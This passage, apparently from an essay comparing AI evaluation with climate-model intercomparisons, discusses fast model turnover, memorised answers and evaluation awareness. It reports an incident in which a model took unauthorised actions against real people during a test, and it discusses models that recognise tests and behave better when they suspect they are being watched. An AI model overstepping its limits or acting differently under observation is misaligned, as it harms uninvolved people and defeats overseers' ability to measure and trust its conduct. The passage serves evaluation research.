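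AI models change fast. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between then and November. They had used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select questions, but Google withdrew it before the main test and redirected requests to a newer model. An intercomparison as slow as CMIP could therefore describe only obsolete systems. Evaluators can reduce this risk by repeating the same experiment on new models, as climate modelers do with the DECK, and by automating most of the tests. Metric hacking is a harder problem, so the experiment needs a steady supply of new questions.

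Finally, developers rarely disclose their training data. Sun and colleagues withheld strong cyclones from FourCastNet during training, but an outside evaluator can't withhold examples from Gemini or Claude, so the model may have memorized a correct answer. Changing a well-known question is a rough substitute. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Such failures can reveal a reliance on memory, but passing doesn't prove that the new version was absent from the training data. Developers could withhold examples from smaller models, though a small model's failure wouldn't prove that a larger one would fail.

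### When a system can recognise a test

A climate model performs the same calculations whether or not anybody is scoring it, but a language model's behaviour can change when its input contains signs that it is being tested.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the test. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation with increasing evidence that the people were real. Mythos 5 kept going, often after reasoning on poor grounds that they were part of the exercise. But when the team asked it directly, it usually said the action would harm real people. A model's good answers about how to act are therefore weak evidence that it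 will act well in a long task.

The investigators left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 behaved better than its predecessors. But its reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that its behaviour was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $b$ of situations that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $r$ of tests. The evaluator then measures a rate of

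$$(1-r)\,b$$

If $b$ is 10 percent, a model that never recognises a test has a measured rate of 10 percent, and one that recognises 80 percent of tests has a measured rate of 2 percent. The second model appears five times safer, although it behaves no better in real use.

To correct for this, evaluators need to know how often models recognise tests and how much that changes their behaviour. Developers have begun to report the first. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that recognising a test shaped a choice in 43 percent of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticises the company for not reporting how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

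Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count misbehaviour in a simulation even if the model's reasoning shows that it had recognised the simulation. In the July incident the model wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, and some models describe their situation as simulated even in ordinary use. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. Records of real use avoid the problem of models recognising tests, much as live forecasts avoid leaked outcomes, but they can't show how a model would behave in a rare situation that hasn't come up yet.
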